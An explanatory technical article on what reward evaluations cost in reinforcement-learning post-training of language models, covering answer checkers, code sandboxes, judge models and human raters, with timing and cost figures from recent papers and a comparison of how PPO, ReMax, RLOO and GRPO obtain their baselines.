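# The Cost of Reward Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning and How It Shapes the Choice of Method

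## What is a reward evaluation, and why count it separately?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a model by scoring its attempts at a task. A person or a program scores each attempt, and a training algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates its first large-scale use on such models to 2022, when OpenAI tuned InstructGPT to the preferences of human raters. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 later learned from problems whose answers a program can check, and the rest of the industry soon adopted the same kind of training (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

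Researchers call the model being trained the policy because, at each step, it assigns probabilities to its possible next tokens (the word fragments a language model writes in) or, if it uses tools, to its next actions. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, and a grader is whatever gives it a score. A reward evaluation is one request to a grader to score one rollout. Each request takes computing time, money or a person's attention, and training methods differ considerably in how many they require.

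### One training step

Lambert gives a small coding task as an example. The policy has to write a Python function, fib(n), that computes Fibonacci numbers, which start with 0 and 1 and continue with each number the sum of the previous two. Three unit tests check that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. A training step on this task has four parts.

1. **Generate.** The policy receives the prompt and writes, say, four programs. It picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the programs differ. Suppose program A is correct. Program B returns 1 for both starting values and therefore 89 for fib(10). Program C handles the starting values but stops its loop one turn early and returns 34. Program D has a syntax error.
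2. **Grade.** A sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, runs each program against the tests. Under an all-or-nothing rule A scores 1 and the others 0. This makes four reward evaluations, however many individual tests the sandbox ran.
3. **Compute advantages.** An advantage is the amount by which a rollout beat some baseline. With the average of the four scores, 0.25, as the baseline, A has an advantage of +0.75 and the other three have −0.25 each.
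4. **Update.** The training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make A's tokens more likely and the tokens of B, C and D less likely. The next step starts from the changed policy.

Some developers give partial credit in proportion to the tests passed. The scores then become 1, 1/3, 2/3 and 0, the average rises to 0.5, and C's advantage moves from −0.25 to about +0.17. Training makes the same faulty program more likely, although the number of evaluations has not changed.

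Either way, the score arrives only when the program is complete. In the simplest methods, every token of a rollout shares one advantage, so C's correct opening lines get the same advantage as its faulty loop. Working out which steps led to the final reward is called credit assignment, and it is the main reason to run more than one evaluation per rollout.

### What happens when the trainer asks for a score

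A verifier is a grader that checks a rollout against a fixed criterion. Some verifiers need very little computation. For the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?", a short text-matching rule extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a fine-tuning service that the company is now retiring, describes a similar string check, which returns 1 or 0, and a text-similarity grader, which measures how much a response overlaps with a reference answer. The service's Python grader runs any scoring function the developer has written, for up to two minutes on two processor cores and without network access, and gives a score of 0 if the function crashes.

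Scoring a software agent takes more work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, train a model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a real repository, taking at most 50 actions. The score is 1 if the final patch passes a set of tests the model has not seen, and 0 otherwise. To run the tests, the trainer needs a working copy of the repository and its software environment.

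When there is no fixed criterion, a second language model can grade the response. The trainer sends it instructions, the response and perhaps a reference answer, and it writes a few steps of reasoning followed by a number. OpenAI clips the number to the permitted range and counts a non-numeric reply as 0. The cost of each request depends on how much text the grading model reads and writes. A reward model is usually cheaper to query because it reads the response once and outputs a number directly, but its developers first have the cost of collecting comparisons in which people or AI systems picked the better of two responses.

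The trainer can also ask a person to read a response and rate it, or to choose between two candidates. Several people often judge the same item, which multiplies the work. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), three raters each audited 1,800 outputs of the trained models, making 5,400 judgments in total. The audit checked the results and supplied no training reward, but judging the same outputs for reward would take just as many judgments.

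Graders can also be combined. In one of OpenAI's examples, a formula averages the scores from an exact check on an email address and a looser check on a name. It is simplest to count this as one reward evaluation, since the trainer receives one number, and to include both checks in its cost.

### The policy gradient

The quantity that training tries to raise is the average score of the policy's rollouts, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$. Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, $\tau$ for a rollout and $R(\tau)$ for its score. The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters so that this average rises:

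$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

A policy-gradient method samples rollouts from the current policy. At each step $t$, it finds the change in parameters that would make the chosen token $a_t$ more likely after the text so far, $s_t$, and multiplies that change by a number $\Psi_t$ that measures how good the outcome was. It then adds up the results over the steps and averages over the rollouts. $\Psi_t$ may be the raw score $R(\tau)$ or an advantage.

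The derivation shows why the score enters the gradient only as a multiplier. The average score is a sum over all possible rollouts of each one's probability times its score. Changing the parameters alters the probabilities, but a given program still passes or fails the same tests. The derivative therefore acts only on the probabilities, and the trainer does not have to differentiate a Python interpreter or a rater's opinion. The identity $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$ turns the result back into an average that the trainer can estimate by sampling. The logarithm of a rollout's probability is a sum with one term per token, plus terms for the environment that do not depend on $\theta$ and drop out of the gradient. Subtracting a baseline from the score can make the estimate much less noisy, and it does not change the average gradient as long as the baseline does not depend on the action in question.

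Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) use this form to compare most training methods in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. They say the methods differ in where the text comes from, in the multiplier and in how they keep the updates stable. Imitating human-written answers uses a multiplier of 1 on every token. Training only on correct samples uses 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, so in the Fibonacci batch it would keep program A and discard the rest.

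Since the reward is a number attached to a rollout, a trainer can store it and reuse it later. Program A's score of 1 stays correct as long as the tests don't change. The sample does go out of date, though, because the formula averages over rollouts of the current policy and A came from an earlier one. Learning from such older rollouts is called off-policy learning, as opposed to on-policy learning from fresh ones. The usual correction for the change in policy weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old.

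A reward model can predict the score instead. The two approaches can also be combined. Meng and colleagues predict the score of every decision, pay to check a random subset and use the errors to correct the estimates. The trainer can also get another score, for example by going back to the faulty loop in program C, having the policy write a different one and running the tests again. A wrong score affects the update as much as a right one, so a cheaper score saves money only if it is accurate enough to train on.

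### The cost account

Three prices cover most of the running cost of training:

**total cost = rollouts × generation price + evaluations × evaluation price + updates × update price**

The Fibonacci step uses four generations, four evaluations and one update. Training on the same batch a second time adds only one update. Grading one alternative ending for each program adds four evaluations and four partial generations. In the ordinary loop every rollout gets one evaluation, so treating generation and grading as a single expense is mostly harmless. Once a method reuses rollouts or branches from them, the number of generations and the number of evaluations diverge. The prices are averages, since longer rollouts and slower test suites cost more, and they exclude one-off expenses such as writing the tests or training a reward model.

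Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, keep a similar account, measured in arithmetic operations. They trained small language models on mathematics problems under roughly equal budgets and varied how much of each budget went to updates. For a model with 3 billion parameters and rule-based rewards, which take almost no computation, the runs with the highest training reward spent about 72% of the budget on updates. When a separate 7-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning, that share fell to about 44%. Wilhelm and Kao do not conclude that model-graded training needs less learning, because the grader used part of the fixed budget. A single total would have hidden this. They used one model family and few repeated runs, so the percentages are no guide for other settings, but the reason to count reward evaluation separately does not depend on the exact figures.

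Leaving part of the work out of the count can also make a method seem to use less compute than it does. Li and colleagues report that their method matches ordinary training with 2.8 to 4.3 times fewer new rollouts, but they add that this is not a saving in compute, because the count omits the branches they re-ran and graded. In total, they used 321 hours on H100 graphics processors (GPUs): 164 for rollouts, 133 for the branches and 24 for updates.

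### Money, waiting, hardware and attention

The formula adds three terms, so they need to share a unit. In practice, the resources used by an evaluation may be measured in dollars, minutes, processor-hours or hours of a specialist's time, which are hard to convert into one another.

Waiting is the clearest case. Suppose that program D looped forever until a two-minute limit stopped it, while the other three checks took a second each. If the four checks run in parallel, they use 123 seconds of processor time and delay the update by 120 seconds. Adding processors would not shorten the wait. A shorter time limit would, but it could fail correct programs that run slowly. The expensive GPUs that carry out the update may sit idle during the wait. In *ReFlow*, Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) found that GPUs were idle for up to 60% of a training iteration in tests on an eight-GPU machine. This happened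 because rollouts varied in length and trainers waited for data, but a slow grader can delay a batch in the same way.

The hardware is not interchangeable either. *RollArt* (2025) describes clusters in which one type of GPU trains the policy, another generates rollouts, CPUs run the software environments, and short-lived cloud functions compute the rewards. Spare capacity in one pool relieves a shortage in another only if the work can move to the spare hardware. Idle CPU cores, for example, can run unit tests but are little help in updating a large model.

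Human attention is the hardest resource to buy more of at short notice, particularly when the task requires expertise. Researchers therefore sometimes budget reward labels in their own unit. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) sets its budgets as the percentage of distinct situations in a dataset that receive a label. Researchers who call rewards "free" also need to specify which resource they mean. Li and colleagues use the word to mean free of human labelling, but their rewards account for the 133 GPU-hours of branches.

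### Two meanings of "replay"

*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues, 2026) defines experience replay as storing rollouts and reusing them several times during training. The trainer keeps each rollout's score too, so reuse needs no new evaluations while the grader stays the same. If the developers retrain the reward model or fix a faulty test, the stored scores are out of date, and updating them requires evaluating the rollouts again.

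Counterfactual replay tests what would have happened if the policy had chosen a different action. The trainer restores a saved state from partway through a rollout, has the policy take another action and finish the attempt, and grades the new ending. Li and colleagues do this at up to four points in each rollout and subtract the new score from the original score to get the advantage of the original action. This takes up to five evaluations per rollout, compared with one in ordinary training. Meng and colleagues re-run both the original action and the alternative, so each decision they check needs two new evaluations.

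Policy-only sampling differs from both because the trainer draws further samples or probabilities from the policy but requests no score beyond the one that each original rollout receives. For example, the trainer might measure how evenly the policy spread its probability over the possible next tokens at each line of program C, to find where the policy was least certain. This takes computing time, and extra generation if the trainer samples new text, but it does not increase the evaluation count.

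Applied once to the four Fibonacci programs, with one midpoint in each for the counterfactual methods, the practices add the following to the bill:

| Practice | New generation | New evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts at the same prompt | 4 full rollouts | 4 |
| Experience replay | none | 0, if the grader is unchanged |
| Counterfactual replay as in Li and colleagues | 4 partial rollouts | 4 |
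| Counterfactual replay as in Meng and colleagues | 8 partial rollouts | 8 |
| Policy-only sampling | none, or ungraded text | 0 |

Researchers have used the phrase "rollout replay" both for reusing stored rollouts and for branching from them. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) further distinguishes two kinds of branching, resuming a model from its original internal state and giving it the earlier text to read again, but the new ending needs a new score in either case. Policy-only sampling has no settled name, and methods often combine it with reward evaluations. For example, Li and colleagues use the policy's own uncertainty to choose where to branch and then grade the branches. If the policy is asked to rate its own answer and that rating serves as the reward, the request counts as a reward evaluation.

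## How much does one evaluation cost, and can the wait be hidden?

One evaluation costs from almost nothing for a text comparison to more than ten dollars for a human judgment, and takes from a fraction of a second to days. Published figures are in seconds per rollout, shares of a training step, or dollars per call.

### Answer matching and code execution

In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed three kinds of grader in otherwise similar runs, training a 14-billion-parameter language model on 32 GPUs. Each step used 128 prompts with eight responses each, so it needed 1,024 evaluations. On mathematics problems, where a rule checks the final answer, grading took 5% of the step time, generating the responses took 72%, and the update took 23%. On programming problems, where a sandbox runs the code, grading took 13%.

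A few slow programs account for much of the time spent running code. Gao and colleagues let programs run for up to 30 seconds, and about 5% of prompts reached that limit. Programs that run this long usually score 0, so the longest waits produce the least informative results. Mathematics checks also ran on ordinary processors, but with a 2-second limit.

Software agents, which work in a whole repository, need heavier tests, but their rollouts are also longer. In *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a training system for coding agents, the agent's work takes up most of the time per attempt. Setting up the sandbox and running the tests take little time on average, but both are occasionally very slow. Du and colleagues therefore give each stage its own time limit. They also leave attempts that fail because of the infrastructure out of the update, since a score of 0 would penalise the policy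 for a broken sandbox.

*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares three graders for training a 9-billion-parameter coding agent: the repository's tests, a trained scoring model, and an agent that reads through the repository to judge the patch without running it. Over 7,680 rollouts, generating one took 2,308 seconds on average, or about 38 minutes. Grading it took between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on the grader. The grading agent was the slowest, but it accounted for only 7.2% of the combined time.

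These timings leave out the work of making a repository testable. Someone has to package its software environment, install the right versions of its dependencies, find the relevant tests and write the scripts that run them and read the results. Zeng and colleagues built their grader mainly to avoid this one-off work, and running time was a secondary concern. They point out that automated set-up pipelines succeed on only a limited share of repositories, and many private or old codebases have no usable tests at all. For a developer with a few hundred repositories and a short training run, the set-up may well cost more than all the evaluations.

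### Starting the sandbox

A coding agent needs a sandbox, and a grader that runs tests needs one too, unless it can use the agent's. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways of providing a sandbox: a single container (a lightweight isolated environment), a commercial hosted sandbox, containers managed by the cluster software Kubernetes, and a cloud virtual machine. They ran fixed sequences of commands and repeated each configuration 100 times.

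For a minimal command, the slowest option, a virtual machine, took up to 110 times as long as the fastest, a hosted sandbox, to provide a usable new environment. On a more realistic job, which included copying a repository, applying a patch and running tests, the slowest option took about 1.9 times as long as the fastest, because the job itself took most of the time. Over a sequence of 150 actions, the fastest option needed 23.4 seconds and the slowest 42.5. Graviet and colleagues project that this 19.1-second difference would add up to 5,316 hours of machine time over a million rollouts.

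All five authors work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, and the hosted sandbox had the best start-up times. They say they used comparable resource limits and avoided optimisations specific to one provider. Those rules may have hurt some options, since an operator of virtual machines would normally keep some running in advance. The study excludes the model's generation and the computation of rewards. It covers only the environment in which a rollout happens, which belongs mostly under generation in the cost account. Nineteen seconds is less than 1% of the 2,308 seconds that an average rollout took in the Dockerless runs. Start-up matters more for short jobs, such as re-running only the last few steps of a rollout.

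### Grading models

The compute a grading model uses depends on its size and how often the trainer calls it, as well as on the length of the text. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, a grading model with 7 billion parameters took 7% of the step time, less than the code sandbox. However, training systems often reserve a fixed set of GPUs for the grading model, for example a quarter of the total, and Gao and colleagues found that a GPU reserved this way was busy only about 22.6% of the time.

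Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, used a procedure that takes much more computation. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions from HealthBench, a test set that gives each question a rubric, a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. A fixed copy of the same model graded the responses, reasoning about each criterion in a separate call. Each training step had 32 questions with four responses each, and each response had 11 criteria on average, so the 128 evaluations required roughly 1,400 calls. Early in training, grading took 254 seconds of a 390-second step, or 65%.

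The grader ran on 32 GPUs of its own, in addition to the 32 that trained the policy, and used an average of about 63 GPU-seconds per evaluation. The training GPUs had to wait for the scores, and the grading GPUs were idle for the rest of the step. When Ye and colleagues let the policy grade its own responses on the 32 training GPUs, grading time fell to 130 seconds and the whole step to 254 seconds. GPU time per step fell by two-thirds, from 6.9 to 2.3 hours, while elapsed time fell by 35%. The researchers caution that the gains depend on details of their implementation. These timings don't establish whether a policy grades its own responses accurately enough.

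Many developers rent a grading model instead and pay by the token. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and writes long research reports, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Each batch had 32 questions and eight rollouts per question. The judge first compared the eight rollouts for each question and wrote criteria that separated the good ones from the bad. It then scored each of the 256 rollouts in a separate call, which returned scores for planning, research, review and the final answer. This makes 288 calls per batch before any retries, of which 256 are reward evaluations and 32 only produce criteria. Further calls judged the notes that the agent wrote about its past attempts.

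Scoring all criteria in one call greatly reduces the input the judge has to process. A rollout had about 8 to 15 criteria, so a separate call for each, as in the medical runs, would have meant roughly 2,000 to 3,800 calls per batch, each with the full rollout in its input. *RubricEM* estimates that its judge cost 60–70% less than that of DR Tulu, the earlier system it built on, which scored each criterion in a separate call. Ye and colleagues accepted the higher cost of separate calls because they wanted an independent judgment on every criterion.

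The judge's listed price was $0.50 per million tokens read and $3 per million written. As an illustration, a call that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 would cost 1.3 cents. At that rate, the 256 scoring calls in a batch would cost about $3.30, and the 1,400 steps behind the published model would cost about $4,700. That is moderate for a run that reserved 10,368 GPU-hours.

The service's limited speed was harder to deal with. The judging phase normally took about five minutes per step. The main run began on four machines with eight GPUs each. After seven days, the team cut it to two machines because the outside services' response rate had become the bottleneck, and the run continued for another 13 days. The agent's web searches also went through a Gemini model, so the judge may not have been the only cause. Either way, the team had GPUs it could not use, and adding more would not have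 shortened the run.

### Human raters

By Lambert's 2026 figures, one human preference, a person's choice between two responses, costs about $1 to more than $10, while the same judgment from an AI model costs less than $0.01. The human judgment therefore costs at least 100 times as much, and for expert work it can cost more than 1,000 times as much. In 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated a narrower gap in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, with AI labels more than ten times cheaper than human ones. The two estimates cover different tasks, so they do not give an exact rate of change. Long inputs raise the price of AI feedback, as in the 1.3-cent call above.

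At $1 to $10 per rating, having people rate the 256 rollouts of one RubricEM batch would cost $256 to $2,560, or about $360,000 to $3.6 million over 1,400 steps. It would also take many hours. If each of the 5,400 human judgments in the audit by Meng and colleagues took five minutes, the audit would have needed 450 hours of work. This is why developers seldom have people score rollouts directly during training, and usually query a reward model instead.

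### Why grading takes 2% of one run and 65% of another

The timings so far, in order of the share that grading took, are:

| Grader and task | Time spent on grading | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest of three graders, coding agent (Zeng and colleagues) | 41 s per rollout | 1.7% of rollout plus grading |
| Answer check, mathematics (Gao and colleagues) | not given in seconds | 5% of the step |
| 7-billion-parameter judge (Gao and colleagues) | not given in seconds | 7% of the step |
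| Agent that explores the repository (Zeng and colleagues) | 180 s per rollout | 7.2% of rollout plus grading |
| Sandboxed code, programming problems (Gao and colleagues) | not given in seconds | 13% of the step |
| 32-billion-parameter judge, late in training (Ye and colleagues) | 285 s per step | 56% of the step |
| The same judge, early in training (Ye and colleagues) | 254 s per step | 65% of the step |

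The order has little to do with how elaborate the grader is. The repository-exploring agent writes two to four questions about the patch, searches separately for the answer to each, and then gives a verdict. It does this twice and averages the results. It still takes a small share of the time, because the rollout it grades involves up to 150 rounds of reading files, editing code and running commands. The medical model, by contrast, writes a single answer of at most 6,144 tokens and uses no tools. Generation and the update together took only about 137 seconds in each early step. A grader that added 180 seconds to such a step would have accounted for 57% of the time.

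Evaluation time also depends on the number of calls and the grader's capacity. Each medical answer required about 11 grader calls, and the grader reasoned before every verdict, so it probably generated more text than the policy did. With twice as many grading GPUs, the 254 seconds might have fallen by nearly half, but more hardware would have sat idle.

Grading's share of step time can change during a run even when the grader stays the same. As the medical answers grew longer during training, grading time rose by 12%, from 254 to 285 seconds, while the rest of the step rose by 65%, from 137 to 226 seconds, so grading's share fell from 65% to 56%. Gao and colleagues' scheduling method, described below, had the opposite effect. It shortened generation but left the code sandbox as it was, so grading grew to nearly 22% of training time.

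The rows of the table also measure different things. The coding agent figures are averages for single rollouts, while the medical figures are the time until a whole batch had its scores. Scoring a batch can take much longer than the average evaluation because the trainer has to wait for the slowest one. Grading's share of elapsed time helps estimate how much a faster grader would speed up training, but it is a poor guide to cost because it leaves out how much hardware the grader uses.

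### Grading while other rollouts finish

In the simplest arrangement, grading starts only when every rollout is complete. If $g_i$ is the time at which rollout $i$ finishes, $E$ the time needed to grade the batch and $U$ the time for the update, one step takes

$$T_{\text{sequential}} = \max_i g_i + E + U.$$

The trainer can instead send each rollout to the grader as soon as it is complete. With $w_i$ for the time that the rollout waits for a free grader and $e_i$ for its own grading time, the step takes

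$$T_{\text{overlapped}} = \max_i \,(g_i + w_i + e_i) + U.$$

Suppose four rollouts finish after 20, 30, 40 and 100 seconds, and one grader needs 15 seconds for each. If the grader starts only when all four are complete, the last score arrives after 160 seconds. If it starts as soon as the first rollout finishes, it scores the first three by 65 seconds and the fourth by 115 seconds, so grading delays the update by 15 seconds instead of 60.

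Four graders that started together at second 100 would also have finished at second 115, so overlap lets one grader do the work of four in this example. If each evaluation takes 40 seconds, however, a single grader falls behind and finishes at second 180, while an unlimited supply of graders would finish by second 140. Once the grader is always busy, only more capacity or fewer evaluations will help.

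This arrangement suits language models because their responses vary so much in length. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, three quarters of the responses had fewer than about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached the limit of 16,000. Most evaluations can therefore finish while a few long responses are still being generated. Grading in this way made training 1.48 times faster for a 7-billion-parameter model with responses of up to 8,000 tokens, and 1.18 times faster for a 32-billion-parameter model with responses of up to 32,000. The second gain is smaller because generation takes up more of each training step.

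RollPacker, Gao and colleagues' system, also shortens the wait for long responses. In most steps it starts 25% more prompts than it needs, and 25% more responses to each, and keeps those that finish first. It queues the slow prompts and handles them together in an occasional long step, so that none is permanently excluded from training. The drawback is extra generation, part of which the system throws away. Faster generation also leaves less time in which to hide the grading, so the slow sandbox then became a problem.

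### Time limits that adapt to the task

For code, RollPacker stops programs that are probably going to fail. It records the longest time that any correct program has needed on a given test, $T_{\text{anchor}}$, and sets the limit for later programs to

$$T_{\text{timeout}} = \min\big(\max(2\text{ s},\; 1.5 \times T_{\text{anchor}}),\; 30\text{ s}\big).$$

If the slowest correct program took 0.8 seconds, the limit is 2 seconds. If it took 6 seconds, the limit is 9, and if it took 25, the limit stays at the maximum of 30. A program that exceeds the limit scores 0. In tests with the 7-billion-parameter model, generation and grading together ran 1.6 times faster on average with the adaptive limit than with a fixed limit of 30 seconds.

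Unlike overlap, this method reduces the total computation. It can also change the reward. A correct program scores 0 if it takes more than 2 seconds and more than 1.5 times as long as the slowest earlier correct program. Because the system stops such a program before it finishes, its running time never raises the limit. Training therefore favours fast solutions over slow but correct ones. This is harmless or even welcome for many programming tasks, but a developer who wants to reward correctness alone should check how many correct programs the limit rejects. Gao and colleagues report validation scores close to those of ordinary training for the system as a whole, which suggests that the effect was small in their runs.

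RollPacker also addresses the grading model's idle GPUs by placing that model on the same GPUs as the policy. It keeps most of the grading model's layers in the computer's main memory and loads them as needed. Together, the three changes to grading (overlap, adaptive limits and shared GPUs) cut the remaining training time by about 35% for the smallest model and 11% for the largest.

### Renting graders for a few seconds

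Demand for grading comes in bursts because many short rollouts finish at about the same time. A developer who reserves enough machines for the peak pays for them while they are idle, but with fewer machines, rollouts have to wait to be graded. *RollArt* instead runs graders as serverless functions, which are short-lived cloud programs that run only on request. This works because most graders keep no memory between calls, so any free machine can grade any rollout, whereas an agent halfway through a task needs its own sandbox.

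Serverless grading reduces the queueing time $w_i$ but not the time $e_i$ of each evaluation. It can even increase $e_i$, because a new function has to start and may have to load a model first. A text comparison or a small test suite starts quickly. A large judge takes longer to load, so a service that keeps the model in memory suits it better. The start-up times measured by Graviet and colleagues indicate how much such choices can matter for very short jobs.

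### Judging during the rollout, and updating before the scores arrive

Grading rollouts while others are still running cannot hide the time spent grading the last one to finish, because no others are running by then. Two other approaches reduce this remaining delay.

*SeekJudge* runs the judge during the rollout, while the policy is still generating. In a long research task, the judge could read early searches while the agent carries out later ones, leaving less to read at the end. This suits criteria that apply to single steps, such as whether a search was relevant, but not tests of a finished patch, which cannot start until the patch is written.

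*StageBreaker* starts back-propagation, which computes how to change each parameter, before the scores arrive. The score enters the policy gradient only as a multiplier, so the trainer can compute the gradient of each rollout's log-probability first and multiply it by the rollout's advantage, $A_i$, later.

The simplest version of this idea needs a lot of memory. Ordinary training adds each rollout's contribution to a running total, which requires knowing the weights $A_i$ in advance. Until the weights are known, the trainer has to store each rollout's gradient separately. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one gradient at two bytes per parameter takes 16 gigabytes, and 256 of them take about 4 terabytes. A practical system has to limit how many rollouts wait for scores at once, or store something smaller than the full gradient.

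Many training methods also clip the update, ignoring a token once its probability has moved too far from its value at generation. Whether a token is clipped can depend on the sign of the advantage. On the first update after generation, the probabilities have not yet moved, so no token is clipped. On later passes over the same batch, the trainer needs at least the sign of the advantage to finish the calculation.

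RollPacker starts training early in a more limited way. Once enough rollouts are complete, it moves some GPUs from generation to back-propagation, where they process only rollouts that already have scores. It waits for the whole batch before updating the parameters, so the result is equivalent to ordinary training. On mathematics problems, moving GPUs this way made the long steps 1.08 times faster.

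### What overlap leaves on the bill

Overlapping grading with the rest of the step can make the step at most twice as fast. If grading takes $E$ seconds and the rest of the step takes $R$, perfect overlap reduces the total from $R + E$ to the larger of the two, so the time halves only when $R$ and $E$ are equal. For an average rollout of the coding agent with the slowest grader, the time could fall from 2,488 to 2,308 seconds, a saving of 7%. For the early steps of the medical model, it could fall from 390 to 254 seconds, which is the time grading takes by itself. To achieve this overlap, the trainer would have to generate new responses while the grader was still working on the previous batch, so the policy would learn from slightly old rollouts.

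In the *RubricEM* run, judging overlapped with gradient computation, so in normal operation the five minutes of judging did not have to add five minutes to the step. The team still paid for every call, and the run still had to wait when the outside services could not answer quickly enough.

Hiding the delay does not change the fees for a grading model, the processor-hours that test suites use, or the GPU-hours of a judge that runs on the developer's own machines. Sharing GPUs or renting graders by the second can lower the hardware bill by leaving less capacity idle, but each evaluation still requires the same computation.

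Human ratings are the extreme case. A rating may arrive a day after the rollout, and no training step is long enough to hide that wait. The trainer can continue with other rollouts in the meantime, but the policy will have changed by the time the rating arrives. The rater's time costs the same whether or not training continues during the wait.

Evaluating every output twice would double the number of evaluations to pay for, even when a run has time to spare. With the coding agent, the second evaluation of each patch could mostly run while slower rollouts finish, so it would add little to the length of the run as long as the grader had the capacity. With the medical model, a second evaluation of every answer would add about 254 seconds to a 390-second step, unless the developer doubled the number of grading GPUs.

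## How many evaluations does an ordinary update use?

Standard training methods score between one and about sixteen rollouts per prompt before an update. The number depends mainly on how they get the baseline, which is ideally the policy's expected score.

| Method | Evaluations per prompt | Source of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 or more, one per rollout | A second network, trained alongside the policy |
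| ReMax | 2 | The score of the policy's most predictable response |
| RLOO and GRPO | G, often 8 or 16 | Other rollouts of the same prompt |
| Single-rollout methods | 1, sometimes after grading the whole dataset once | Other prompts, or earlier scores |

### PPO and the learned baseline

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a critic, a network that reads the text so far and predicts the final score. If $V(s_t)$ is the prediction at step $t$ and $r_t$ the reward received there, the advantage is

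$$\hat A_t = \sum_{\ell \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^\ell \delta_{t+\ell}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The settings $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much later steps count. When the only reward is the final score $R$ and both settings are 1, the predictions in between cancel and the advantage is $R - V(s_t)$. One evaluation is therefore enough for a whole rollout, and the same score trains the critic. However, the critic takes up memory and computing time. Xu and Ding point out in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) that it is typically as large as the policy.

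The critic can also be wrong. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) checked critics by generating many continuations from points within a response and measuring how often they succeeded. The true chance of success often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. Suppose the policy has a 60% chance of success before it writes the faulty loop in program C, and none afterwards. An accurate critic gives the loop an advantage of −0.6 and the later lines 0, because the program is already certain to fail when they are written. A critic that predicts 0.3 throughout gives the loop and every later line −0.3.

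Part of the cause is that the critic has the same target, the final score, at every token. For a response of $T$ tokens with predictions $v_t$ and average prediction $\bar v$, its loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

The second part penalises any variation within the response, even when the real chance of success varies. Li, Yan and colleagues partly fixed this, with no extra evaluations, by training the critic at only three well-separated points per response. The critic's squared error fell by 11% to 36%, depending on how far into the response they measured it.

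### ReMax, RLOO and GRPO

ReMax replaces the critic with one additional response. The policy writes this response greedily, always choosing its most likely next token, and the grader scores it. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the method, the greedy score is the baseline for the sampled response:

$$A = R(y_{\text{sampled}}) - R(y_{\text{greedy}}).$$

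ReMax evaluates two responses per prompt, one sampled and one greedy, but the policy learns only from the sampled one. The advantage is the difference between their scores. ReMax therefore suits reward models, whose scores rarely tie. With pass/fail scores, the advantage is zero whenever both responses pass or both fail. If the greedy response fails and sampled responses pass 10% of the time, ReMax needs 20 evaluations on average to get one nonzero advantage.

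REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to language models, samples $G$ rollouts of a prompt and uses each as part of the baseline for the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

In RLOO, every evaluation serves both as a training score and as part of a baseline. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that RLOO, like ReMax, saves the memory a critic would occupy. According to Lambert, leaving a rollout's own score out of its baseline keeps the gradient unbiased.

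Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also needs $G$ evaluations, but it includes the rollout's own score in the average and divides by the standard deviation of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

In the Fibonacci batch, where one of the four programs passes, RLOO gives program A an advantage of +1 and the others −0.33 each. GRPO gives A +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Including the rollout's own score in the mean, as GRPO does, shrinks the RLOO advantage by the constant factor $(G-1)/G$. GRPO's division by the standard deviation matters more, because it changes how much one prompt counts relative to another.

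### Learned and sampled baselines compared

A simple calculation shows how accurate a learned baseline has to be. For a prompt with success rate $p$ and a baseline $b$ fixed in advance, the average squared advantage under pass/fail scoring is

$$p(1-p) + (p-b)^2.$$

The first term comes from the randomness of the outcome, and no baseline can remove it. The second is the noise added by an inaccurate baseline. In RLOO, this noise averages $p(1-p)/(G-1)$. With eight rollouts and a success rate of 50%, it equals the noise from a learned baseline that is off by 0.19. At a success rate of 10%, the equivalent error is 0.11. A critic more accurate than this adds less noise than RLOO's baseline and needs only one evaluation per prompt. RLOO's eight evaluations also let the policy learn from eight rollouts, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

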